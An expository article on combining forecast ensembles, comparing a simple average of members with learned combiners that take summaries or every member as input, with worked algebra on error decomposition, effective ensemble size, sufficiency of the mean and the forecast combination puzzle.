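# Averaging an ensemble of forecasts or using every member as an input

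## What an ensemble is and four ways to use it

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts of the same quantity for the same time, and each forecast in it is a *member*. The simplest way to use an ensemble is to average it. Francis Galton observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the real weight, and a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made combining forecasts a field of research. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2021 the subject appeared in 13.8% of the forecasting papers in the Web of Science database. The alternative to averaging is to give every member to a model that learns from past cases how to turn them into one forecast. Which works better depends a lot on where the members come from.

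### A weather centre and a panel of economists

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state grow into large differences in the weather some days later, and nobody knows the starting state exactly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs its model many times to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, the centre began issuing forecasts in 1979 with no estimate of their uncertainty and produced its first ensemble in 1992. It now makes 51 forecasts at a time. One, the control, starts from the best available data and uses the unaltered model. The other 50 start from slightly different states and use slightly altered versions of the model. The centre runs the ensemble four times a day on a grid of about 9 km, according to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of its user guide.

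The *ensemble mean* is the equally weighted average of the members. The *spread* is how far the members lie from one another, usually their standard deviation. For members $f_1, \ldots, f_K$ with mean $\bar f$, that is the square root of

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\bar f)^2 .$$

Economists produce ensembles without running a common model. The European Central Bank (ECB) has asked outside experts for their forecasts every quarter since January 1999. The ECB's *Background on the survey of professional forecasters* describes the respondents as people who work for banks, research institutes and other firms, and who give both single figures and probability distributions for inflation, growth and unemployment. The ECB (2026) received 53 responses in the round of 1 to 6 July 2026, and the individual forecasts had changed in ways that the averages did not show. The average forecast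 of euro-area inflation for 2026 was 2.7%, the same as three months before. According to the ECB (2026), some respondents had lowered their figures because energy prices had dropped, while others had raised theirs because the war in the Middle East had lasted longer than they expected. The average longer-term forecast also stayed at 2.0%, but the share of respondents who gave exactly 2.0% rose from about 55% to about 65%.

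The members of an ensemble can also repeatedly all be wrong in the same direction. A weather model on a coarse grid flattens mountains, so it may treat a valley as high ground and forecast it too cold on most winter mornings. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs under the same conditions, so a model can learn to correct it. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) lists the model's resolution, its map of the terrain and its simplified physics as sources of error that all members share. Averaging does not remove such errors. *Post-processing* tries to remove them by correcting a forecasting model's output with a statistical model trained on past forecasts and outcomes. A *learned combiner* is any model trained on past cases to turn the members into one forecast, from a weighted average to a neural network.

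### Members that can and cannot be told apart

*Interchangeable* members, which the literature calls exchangeable, come from the same process, so their order doesn't matter. *Distinguishable* members each have a lasting identity, such as a particular model, forecaster or starting date. *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members* (Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting, 2010) used one ensemble of each kind, both from the University of Washington. In the smaller one, a single regional weather model ran eight times, each time with starting and boundary conditions from a different global model. One member always used the Japanese global model, so a forecaster could track how well that member did. The larger ensemble had 80 members that differed only in random perturbations, so member 17 had no more in common with the previous month's member 17 than with any other member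 from that month.

Fraley and colleagues also tried ignoring the difference between distinguishable and interchangeable members. Their method weights each member by its recent performance, and they let it estimate a separate weight for each of the 80 interchangeable members from the latest 30 days of data. These weights fluctuated noisily over time, but their sum barely changed, and neither did the accuracy of the forecasts over 226 test days in 2007. For the two ensembles together, this mistaken version needed 88 weights, while the correct version needed nine: one for each of the eight distinguishable members and one shared by the other 80. The 79 extra weights only added computing time, as one would expect if the labels on interchangeable members carry no information.

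Ensemble members are formally interchangeable if relabelling them would change nothing. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) uses this definition and notes that interchangeable members may still be correlated, provided every pair is correlated to the same degree. Fifty interchangeable members may therefore hold far less information than fifty independent ones.

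Ensembles often contain both interchangeable and distinguishable members. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) follows the usual practice of treating ECMWF's fifty perturbed members as interchangeable. The control is distinguishable from them, since ECMWF reports that each perturbed member is less skilful than the control when averaged over many forecasts. In a *lagged ensemble*, the members start from different dates and can be distinguished by their age. Orlova, Liu and colleagues (2022) used one in *Beyond Ensemble Averages*, an American climate ensemble with 24 members and four new starts every fifth day.

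How to group an ensemble's members is partly the analyst's decision. *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models* (2015) uses a European ensemble called GLAMEPS, which combines four model configurations, each with a control, six perturbed members and six lagged ones. The study fits models with the members in twelve groups, then with the lag ignored, and then with all 52 members in one group.

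### Four ways to use the members

Three invented ensembles, each of ten temperature forecasts, make it easier to see what a forecaster keeps and what is lost.

| Ten members (°C) | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| five at 9.5, five at 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0% |
| five at 7, five at 13 | 10 | 3.2 | 50% |
| nine at 9, one at 19 | 10 | 3.2 | 10% |

One way is to **issue the mean as the forecast**, which gives 10 °C in all three cases. This method has no parameters to fit, so it needs no record of past forecasts, which is a large advantage where records are short. It discards the ensemble's spread and shape, as well as which member made which forecast, and it does not correct systematic errors.

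**A learned combiner can take the mean as input.** It may learn to correct a mean that runs a degree and a half too cold at this station in winter. It can also take in the station's altitude, the season or last month's observations. According to Orlova and colleagues, earlier machine-learning work on forecasts several weeks ahead mostly went no further than this. The combiner still receives the same number, 10, for all three ensembles, so it cannot treat them differently.

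**Give the combiner the mean and other summary statistics.** *Summary statistics* are a few numbers that describe an ensemble, such as its mean and standard deviation. Using them is the standard approach in weather post-processing. Gneiting and colleagues introduced the classic method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), in 2005. It produces a whole probability distribution for the outcome. The centre is a linear function of the members, and the variance is $c + dS^2$, where $S^2$ is the ensemble variance, so a wide ensemble leads to a wide forecast. Rasp and Lerch replaced the linear formulas with a neural network in 2018. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) attributes the popularity of their network partly to the ease of adding further inputs. A combiner that receives the standard deviation can distinguish the first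 ensemble in the table from the other two. It can't distinguish the second from the third, although one of them makes a temperature above 12 °C five times as likely as the other.

**The combiner can take every member as an input.** If the members are distinguishable, each can always go in the same slot. The slot then identifies the member, and no information is lost. For interchangeable members a fixed slot means nothing, and two common remedies are to sort the members, so that the first slot always holds the coldest, or to use a network that takes an unordered set. *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks* (Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple design for such a network. A small network processes each member separately, with the same parameters for all. A pooling step then merges the results, in the simplest case by averaging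 them, and a second network turns the merged numbers into the forecast. Any averaging therefore happens after each member has been processed. If the first network learned to output 1 for a member above 12 °C and 0 otherwise, the pooled average would be the share of members above 12 °C, which is the last column of the table.

An unordered set keeps every value and drops only the labels, which carry no information when members are interchangeable. But learning from every member is harder than learning from a summary. A more complex network has more parameters to fit, and *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* identifies the larger training set this requires as the main drawback of the neural approach. The model may also fail to use the extra detail. If that detail is mostly noise, a model given every member may do no better than one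 given the mean, and with little data it may well do worse.

### Weighting and summarising are separate questions

Arguments about averaging tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether to give every member the same weight (*equal weights*), which produces the simple average. The second is whether to reduce the members to a summary before any model receives them.

It is easy to see why people confuse them, because in a linear model with interchangeable members they come to the same thing. A regression on all $M$ members has the form $a + b_1x_1 + \cdots + b_Mx_M$. If the members are interchangeable there is no reason for the coefficients to differ, and *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (2020) accordingly sets them equal:

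$$a + b\,(x_1 + \cdots + x_M) = a + bM\bar{x}.$$

If a model gives all fifty members the same coefficient and adds them up, only their mean affects the result. This is no longer true if the model applies a nonlinear function to each member before adding, as the set network does. The set network therefore treats all members alike without being restricted to a summary chosen in advance. A model can also weight members unequally and still use only means. The GLAMEPS study gives each of its twelve groups its own coefficient, but the members within a group share that coefficient, so each group affects the result only through its mean.

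Wang and colleagues discuss the *forecast combination puzzle*, the repeated finding that equal weights match or beat weights estimated to be optimal. This finding is about weights in a combination, and it does not show that the members contain no information beyond their mean. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) argues that methods with shared coefficients leave additional information in the members mostly undetected. Only a comparison can show whether there is enough of it to matter.

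### Three measures of error

*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome; lower is better. Because the differences are squared, an error of 3 degrees counts nine times as much as an error of 1. It is calculated from a single forecast value for each outcome, so a forecaster gets no credit for being right about the uncertainty. If the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, the mean of each ensemble in the table has a squared error of 9.

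The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges a whole forecast distribution, and again lower is better. With $F(z)$ the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ the actual outcome, Höhlein and colleagues give it as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

where the second term is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. A distribution scores well when it puts its probability close to what happened. For an outcome of 13 °C, the ensemble split between 7 and 13 has a CRPS of 1.5 and the ensemble with nine members at 9 has 3.3. Had the outcome been 9 °C, the scores would have been 1.5 and 0.1. The score is in the units of the forecast, and for a forecast of one definite value it equals the absolute error. It also serves as a training target: Rasp and Lerch's method minimises it, and so does the training of ECMWF's machine-learned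 ensemble of 50 members, as ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by answering 50% every time. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$", integrated over every $z$.

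### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematics can show when the mean contains all the useful information in the members, and how much accuracy a forecaster loses by estimating weights from a short record. Finding out whether a given ensemble meets the assumptions takes controlled experiments. Most of these use weather ensembles, which have long archives of past forecasts and known outcomes. The best experiments change only the input. Höhlein and colleagues, for example, compare networks that receive all the members with networks that receive summary statistics, and train both under otherwise identical conditions, so a difference in score has few other explanations. Even so, the result has been shown only for the ensemble, variable and amount of training data tested, and results for distinguishable members do not carry over to interchangeable ones.

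Surveys and forecasting competitions show how averages and learned combiners have performed on real problems, with changing panels and shifting economies. They are good evidence of what works in practice but weak evidence of why, because the methods in a competition usually differ in many ways at once. The newest evidence comes from comparisons of pooled forecasts from language models. Repeated answers from one model to the same question are close to interchangeable, while answers from different models are distinguishable, so these comparisons can test both cases on the same questions. Their value as evidence depends on how many questions have resolved and whether the models could have had access to the answers.

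## Theory: what an average keeps and what it discards

Averaging reduces error compared with picking one member, which follows from algebra that holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome. A model that sees every member may still do better than one that sees only the average, because the members can contain information that the average loses. This second argument is almost as general as the first.

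### Why the mean beats a typical member

Take $M$ members $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ with mean $\bar x$, and let $y$ be the outcome. The error of each member splits into its distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

$$x_i-y=(x_i-\bar x)+(\bar x-y).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. Squaring produces a cross term, $2(x_i-\bar x)(\bar x-y)$, but this averages to zero because the members' deviations from their own mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

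$$(\bar x-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their variance about the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this for ensembles of neural networks and called the variance term the ambiguity. (It divides by $M$, whereas the $S^2$ of the previous section divides by one less.)

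Suppose the forecasts are 18, 20 and 25 and the outcome is 20. The mean is 21, so its squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The difference between these two averages is 1, which equals the squared error of the mean.

A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never has a larger squared error than the members have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever any two members differ. It can still be less accurate than the best member. Here the forecast of 20 was exactly right, although nobody could have known that beforehand. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) compares 28 models of COVID-19 in the United States with a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation. The combined forecast had 66% of the naive forecast's absolute error, about the same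 as the best single model (67%) and much less than the median model (87%).

More disagreement lowers the mean's squared error if the members' average squared error stays the same. Changing the forecast of 25 to 30 raises the variance from 8.67 to 27.56, but it raises the average squared error by more, from 9.67 to 34.67, so the mean's squared error grows from 1 to 7.11. Averaging still needs some disagreement to help, because, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a million identical networks carry no more information than one.

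The gain from averaging also depends partly on the error measure. If every member lies on the same side of the outcome, the absolute error of the mean equals the average absolute error of the members, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Squared error still improves, because it penalises larger errors more than proportionally. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

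The algebra does not require normal distributions or interchangeable members. It also applies to probability forecasts, where $y$ is 1 or 0 and the squared errors are Brier scores. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for forecasts from language models, and cites a 2023 extension to other scores, including the logarithmic score.

### Errors the members share

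The identity applies to one outcome at a time. To see how much another member is worth, consider errors over many cases. Suppose that every member is right on average, that its errors have variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean's error is a double sum over all pairs of members, divided by $M^2$. In $M$ of the terms a member meets itself, and each contributes $s^2$. In the other $M(M-1)$ two different members meet, and each contributes $r s^2$. (*Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (2026) splits the variance of an ensemble mean in the same way.) The result is

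$$\frac{s^2\,\bigl(1+(M-1)r\bigr)}{M}=r s^2+\frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks the second term on the right but does not change the first. With $s^2 = 4$ and $r = 0.5$, the error variance is 2.2 for ten members and 2.02 for a hundred, and it stays above $r s^2 = 2$ however many members are added.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss as a number of members: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For an average, this *effective number of members* is

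$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)r},$$

which can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation $r$ | 5 members | 10 members | 50 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 14.49 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.67 |

Even a correlation that looks negligible matters in a large ensemble. *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013) found a correlation of 0.05 between members in one set of long-range wave forecasts. The study treats the forecasts as samples of possible storms, so it correlates the forecasts themselves, but the same formula applies. With that correlation, fifty members are worth about 14 independent samples.

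The last row of the table is close to what Dudley and Eisenberg measured for models of weekly COVID-19 cases. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.60. When the models were grouped into three clusters, the errors of models in the same cluster correlated at 0.82. The 0.60 is rough because different pairs overlapped in different periods, but at that correlation 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

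A high correlation between members' errors need not be a defect in the ensemble. Forecasters call an ensemble *reliable* if the outcome behaves like one more member. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, define this formally as the condition that relabelling the members and the true state together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The expected squared error of the mean of $M$ members is then $(M+1)/M$ times the expected ensemble variance $S^2$. For a single member it is $2S^2$, because the member and the outcome each vary around the predictable part of the weather with variance $S^2$. Averaging can therefore at best halve the squared error, from $2S^2$ towards $S^2$, and no other use of these members can remove the remaining half. The errors of any two members correlate at exactly 0.5, since both contain the same unpredictable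 movement of the outcome, so the effective number of members stays below 2 however many there are.

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, writes the error of each member as $b(x)+\delta_m(x)$. The term $b(x)$ is a systematic error of the forecasting method that all members share under conditions $x$, and $\delta_m(x)$ is the member's own deviation. Because $b(x)$ cancels in the differences between members, the spread does not show how large it is. The mean keeps all of $b(x)$, but a learned combiner that receives $x$ and the mean can remove it without using the individual members.

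### Why all the members can never be worth less than their mean

Averaging an ensemble discards information, because the individual members cannot be recovered from their mean. A model that receives every member can still compute the mean and ignore everything else, so with unlimited data to learn from, the best model that sees all the members cannot do worse than the best model that sees only the mean.

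This can be stated exactly. For squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome over all cases that look the same to the forecaster. Let $f$ be that forecast for someone who sees only the mean, and $g$ for someone who sees every member. Write $y-f=(y-g)+(g-f)$, square and average over all cases. The cross term vanishes as it did before, this time because $y-g$ averages to zero among cases with the same members:

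$$E\,(y-f)^2=E\,(y-g)^2+E\,(g-f)^2 .$$

The gain from keeping the members is the average squared difference between the forecast that uses every member and the one that uses only their mean. It is zero if the members never change the forecast, and small if they change it rarely or only slightly.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that more information never worsens the score of the best possible forecast. Their proof covers squared error, the common scores for other point forecasts, and scores for whole distributions. For a point forecast, the score stays the same if both sets of information lead to the same number. For a distribution, it stays the same only if the members carry no further information about the outcome once the mean is known. The mean can therefore be enough to forecast the expected temperature but not the probability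 of frost.

### When the mean holds everything

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if nothing is lost by discarding the data behind it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) defines one forecasting scheme as sufficient for another if someone who has only the first could imitate the second, with the imitation bearing the same relation to the outcome as the original. The mean of an ensemble is therefore sufficient if someone who knows only the mean could use a random-number generator to produce a set of members as useful as the real ones.

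This is possible if the members are interchangeable and, together with the outcome, follow a normal distribution whose variances and correlations are the same every day. The proof starts with the deviation of one member from the mean, $x_i-\bar x$.

- All members have the same covariance with the outcome, because they are interchangeable. The mean has that covariance too, so the deviation has none with the outcome.
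- By the same symmetry, every member has the same covariance with the mean, so the deviation has none with the mean either.
- For quantities that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. The deviations are noise with a fixed size, unrelated to both the mean and the outcome.

Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, use a model of this kind for winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. Each member is a constant plus a multiple of a predictable signal plus its own noise, and the outcome is a constant plus the signal plus its own noise. Given the parameters, the best forecast is a straight-line function of the ensemble mean. They assumed normality and constant noise variance, which would be hard to test with twenty winters of data.

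If the noise is not normal, the mean may not be sufficient, even when the members are interchangeable and the size of the noise is constant. Suppose each member is equally likely to fall anywhere within 3 degrees of the true signal, and four members come out at 4, 9, 9 and 10. Their mean is 8, but the signal must be exactly 7, the only value within 3 degrees of both 4 and 10. Only the lowest and highest members matter here, and a forecaster who received only the mean could not work out the signal.

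Interchangeable members need no coefficients of their own, so *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea* (2025) uses only the mean and standard deviation of its 50 members as inputs. This can still lose information held in other quantities that don't depend on the order of the members, such as the lowest and highest members in the example above. The members may also not be interchangeable. According to *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*, different weather models produce the odd- and even-numbered members of the Canadian ensemble, and their precipitation forecasts differ visibly. The study splits such an ensemble into interchangeable parts, which gives a combiner two means instead of one.

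### What the spread adds

Two ensembles of five temperature forecasts both average 2 °C. The members of the first are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, all above freezing. The members of the second are −2, −1, 2, 5 and 6, two of which are below freezing. The average discards this difference, which would matter to a council deciding whether to salt the roads.

The gap formula measures this loss. Suppose that frost occurs on 40% of nights with a wide ensemble and on no nights with a narrow one, and that the two kinds of night are equally common. The best forecast from the mean alone is 20% every night, which earns an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who also sees the spread forecasts 40% on the wide nights and 0% on the narrow ones, and scores 0.12. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which the two forecasts differ every night.

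Real gains depend on whether the spread follows the size of the errors. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity shows that the members' average squared error can never be smaller than their variance. Members that lie far apart must therefore be making large errors on average, but members that lie close together may all be wrong in the same way. In one experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to learn a square wave, at each step adding the training example, out of 800 random candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better than with examples chosen at random.

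For weather, the spread is informative but much less so than the mean. *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, an early study of temperature ensembles, estimated that the spread could predict variations in uncertainty equal to 20% to 55% of the average uncertainty. *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation* found that the mean was about four times as useful as the spread for probabilistic temperature forecasts at short range, 10 to 20 times at medium range and roughly 100 times at the longest range, though the exact ratios depend on the measure used. Siegert and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tippett and colleagues in which keeping the year-to-year changes in spread did not improve seasonal rainfall forecasts.

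The spread can also duplicate information the model already has. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined 928 forecasts for financial assets by a council of AI advisers. Where the advisers disagreed more, their errors were larger. But they disagreed most about assets whose prices had already been volatile, and volatility predicted the errors better. With volatility in the model, the standardised coefficient on disagreement was 0.006, with an interval from −0.072 to 0.079, compared with 0.358 for volatility. The theorem about information still holds in this case, but the gain from adding disagreement is close to zero.

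### How spread can improve a point forecast

If the accuracy of the ensemble mean varies from day to day, the ensemble's spread matters for the single best forecast as well as for probabilities.

Measure temperatures as departures from the seasonal normal, and suppose that actual departures have variance 4. Five members make independent errors around the truth. On settled days each error has variance 5, so their mean has an error variance of 1. On unsettled days the figures are 20 and 4. If the mean is 5 degrees above normal, part of that departure is probably error, and the best forecast keeps only the fraction

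$$\frac{4}{4+\text{error variance of the mean}},$$

which also follows from the formula of Siegert and colleagues for their signal-plus-noise model. The fraction is 0.8 on settled days and 0.5 on unsettled ones. The same mean of 5 degrees above normal should therefore become a forecast of 4 degrees above normal or of 2.5, depending on the spread.

If the two kinds of day are equally common, the raw mean has a mean squared error of 2.5. Multiplying the mean by a well-chosen constant factor, 0.62, lowers the error to 1.54, and letting the factor depend on the spread lowers it to 1.40. Most of the improvement comes from damping the mean, and using the members' spread adds a smaller amount.

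A linear model that receives the spread as an extra term can't obtain that last part. The spread determines how far to pull the forecast towards normal, which may mean moving it up or down. Over many days the two directions cancel, so a regression of the form $a+b\bar x+cS$ gives $c=0$. The model needs the product of spread and mean, which statisticians call an interaction. It must either receive that product as an input or be able to form it, as a neural network can.

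If the members' errors are independent, the effect shrinks quickly as the ensemble grows. With fifty members instead of five, the mean's error variance falls to 0.1 or 0.4, and the fractions become 0.98 and 0.91. Using the spread then lowers the mean squared error by only about 2% compared with a single factor. In a large ensemble, the spread can improve the point forecast substantially only if the errors that members share are also larger on days with a wide spread.

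Members of large ensembles do share such errors. *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration* found that the ensemble mean varied too much and needed damping towards normal, presumably because the members resembled one another more than they resembled the observations. Many weather centres take a match between an ensemble's average spread and the average error of its mean as evidence of reliability, but this check may miss the problem. Dirkson and Buehner show that the two can match even though each member varies too much over the seasons or years. When such an ensemble predicts a marked departure from normal, the outcome tends to fall among its least extreme members.

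### Whether averaging hides the biases of individual members

Most biases do not justify keeping the members separate. The common argument for doing so is that each member has its own systematic errors, which a model could correct one by one if averaging had not mixed them together.

Suppose member A always runs 3 degrees too warm and member B always 1 degree too cold. Correcting each and then averaging gives $\tfrac12\,[(A-3)+(B+1)]$, which is 1 degree less than the mean of A and B. A combiner given only the mean can learn this constant bias of 1 degree from past cases and subtract it, which gives the same result while estimating one number instead of two. The same holds for any number of members with constant biases. According to Wang and colleagues, one argument for simple averages is that they cancel individual biases "in many cases". Biases of opposite signs do cancel at least partly,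 but a learned correction removes any constant bias that remains in the mean.

When members' biases depend on an observed condition, a combiner can still correct the mean if it also receives that condition. If A is 3 degrees too warm in winter and right in summer, while B is 1 degree too cold all year, the mean is 1 degree too warm in winter and half a degree too cold in summer. Given the date, the combiner can correct both errors.

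All this assumes that the same members enter the average every time. If B drops out for a week, the average runs 3 degrees too warm in winter instead of 1, and a correction learned from the full pair will be off by 2. In panels of people, where forecasters come and go, the bias of the average depends on who answered, so it helps to know each forecaster's bias. Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, found that stock analysts who forecast company earnings have significant individual biases but differ only modestly in expertise. Accounting for both improved accuracy by 20% to 30% over the consensus average. That average was uncorrected, so subtracting a typical bias from it would probably have achieved part of this gain.

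Members with fixed identities help beyond a corrected mean in three situations.

An equal-weight average ignores differences in reliability. Suppose forecasts A and B have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 9. Their mean has an error variance of 2.5, which is worse than A alone. Weighting A by 0.9 and B by 0.1 lowers the variance to 0.9. In practice, optimal weights have to be estimated, and the estimation error can outweigh the gain.

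Ensemble members can differ in how strongly their forecasts vary with the outcome. Suppose member A follows the departure from normal fully, member B stays near normal whatever happens, and each adds independent noise of variance 1. Their mean then contains half the departure. Doubling the mean restores the full departure but raises the error variance to 2, compared with 1 for A alone.

Differences between ensemble members reveal a condition that the combiner does not observe. Suppose two weather models, A and B, are both right over bare ground, but over snow A runs 3 degrees too warm and B runs 1 degree too warm. The combiner receives no information about snow, but it can infer snow when A's forecast is 2 degrees warmer than B's.

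| Ground | Outcome (°C) | Model A | Model B | Mean | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose models A and B are both correct when there is no snow, but with snow A forecasts 2 °C more than B and their mean is 2 °C too warm. A mean of 2 °C could then go with an actual temperature of 2 °C or 0 °C. If the two cases are equally likely, the best forecast from the mean alone is 1 °C, which is always wrong by 1 °C. A combiner that receives both forecasts can detect snow from the 2 °C gap and subtract 2 °C from the mean. Even a linear model can do this here, with weights of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A. The mean would be enough if the combiner also had a snow observation.

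In this example, the size of the gap alone identifies snow, so the spread of two unlabelled members is enough. Labels become necessary if a gap in the opposite direction calls for a different correction. The example applies only when the gap stands out from the ordinary noise in both models, and a 2-degree difference between two real forecasts may be just noise.

### How much data the gain requires

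The theorem compares the best possible forecasts from two sets of information. In practice, forecasters estimate the combining rule from past cases, and estimation error keeps their forecasts from being the best possible. Holzmann and Eulert's test can detect the value of extra information only if this error is negligible, which they call a "rather strong assumption".

The gain from using the spread can be small. In the damping example with five members, a model that uses it can reduce the error of a single factor by at most 0.14, from 1.54 to 1.40. If learning the interaction adds more than 0.14 of error, the model that uses the spread will be less accurate than the single factor. The number of past cases needed to keep the estimation error below the gain depends on the number of parameters, the noise in the outcomes and how stable the members' behaviour is over time, none of which appears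 in the theorem.

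## Theory: the cost of learning weights, and why equal weights are hard to beat

The simplest learned combiner is a weighted average. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error. According to Wang and colleagues, Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets in 1974. The weights are optimal if the forecaster knows how accurate the members are and how their errors correlate. In practice forecasters estimate both from past cases, and the estimated weights often do no better than equal ones.

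### The weights with the smallest error

Suppose that every member is right on average and that the weights sum to one, so the combination is right on average too. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the members' errors, with the error variances on its diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The combination with weights $w$ has error variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Minimising this under the condition $\mathbf 1^\top w=1$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives

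$$\Sigma w=\lambda\mathbf 1 .$$

The left side lists the covariance of each member's error with the combined error, so at the best weights these covariances are all equal. If one member had a higher covariance than another, moving a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the error. Solving for $w$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the weights sum to one, gives

$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

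with error variance $1/(\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$.

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4, equal weights give an error variance of $(1+4)/4=1.25$, which is worse than using the first forecast alone. The optimal weights, which are inversely proportional to the variances, are 0.8 and 0.2 and give an error variance of 0.8.

Correlated errors can make a weight negative. If the same two errors correlate at 0.8, the optimal weights are 1.33 and −0.33, which moves the combination from the better forecast away from the worse one by a third of the gap between them. This helps because the two errors tend to have the same sign and the worse forecast's errors are larger, so when the worse forecast lies far above the better one, both are probably too high. The error variance is again 0.8, against 2.05 for equal weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The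 forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

### The puzzle

If the variances and correlations are known, optimal weights can't do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the options. In practice the weights must be estimated, and they often do worse. Bates and Granger already understood that estimated weights might not perform better, according to Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025). Robert Clemen reviewed two decades of such results in 1989 and asked why the simple average was so robust. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found that the methods that adapted least to the data were among the best. They named the pattern the *forecast combination puzzle*.

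It is a puzzle that equal weights are hard to beat, because estimating the weights takes only an ordinary linear regression with $M-1$ coefficients for $M$ members, and linear regression usually works well. Elliott and Liao point out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is small to begin with.

### When equal weights are optimal, or nearly so

Equal weights satisfy $\Sigma w=\lambda\mathbf 1$ exactly when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Golden Criterion" in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* and state it as the requirement that $\mathbf 1$ be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

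Interchangeable members always meet the condition, since they share one variance and one correlation. The differences between the weights Fraley and colleagues estimated for 80 such members were therefore only noise. So the puzzle is about distinguishable members, some of which also meet the condition. For example, four members with equal variances have equal row sums if each is correlated at 0.7 with two of the others and at 0.3 with the third.

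If the rows differ, the relative loss from equal weights is smaller when the outcome is less predictable. Elliott and Liao split each member's error into a shock that nobody could have foreseen and the member's own noise. The shock is the same for all members, so it adds the same number to every entry of $\Sigma$. This leaves the optimal weights unchanged and raises every combination's error variance by the same amount. If the two forecasts with variances 1 and 4 also share a shock of variance 5, equal weights give an error variance of 6.25 and optimal weights 5.8, so the advantage of optimal weights falls from 36% to 7%.

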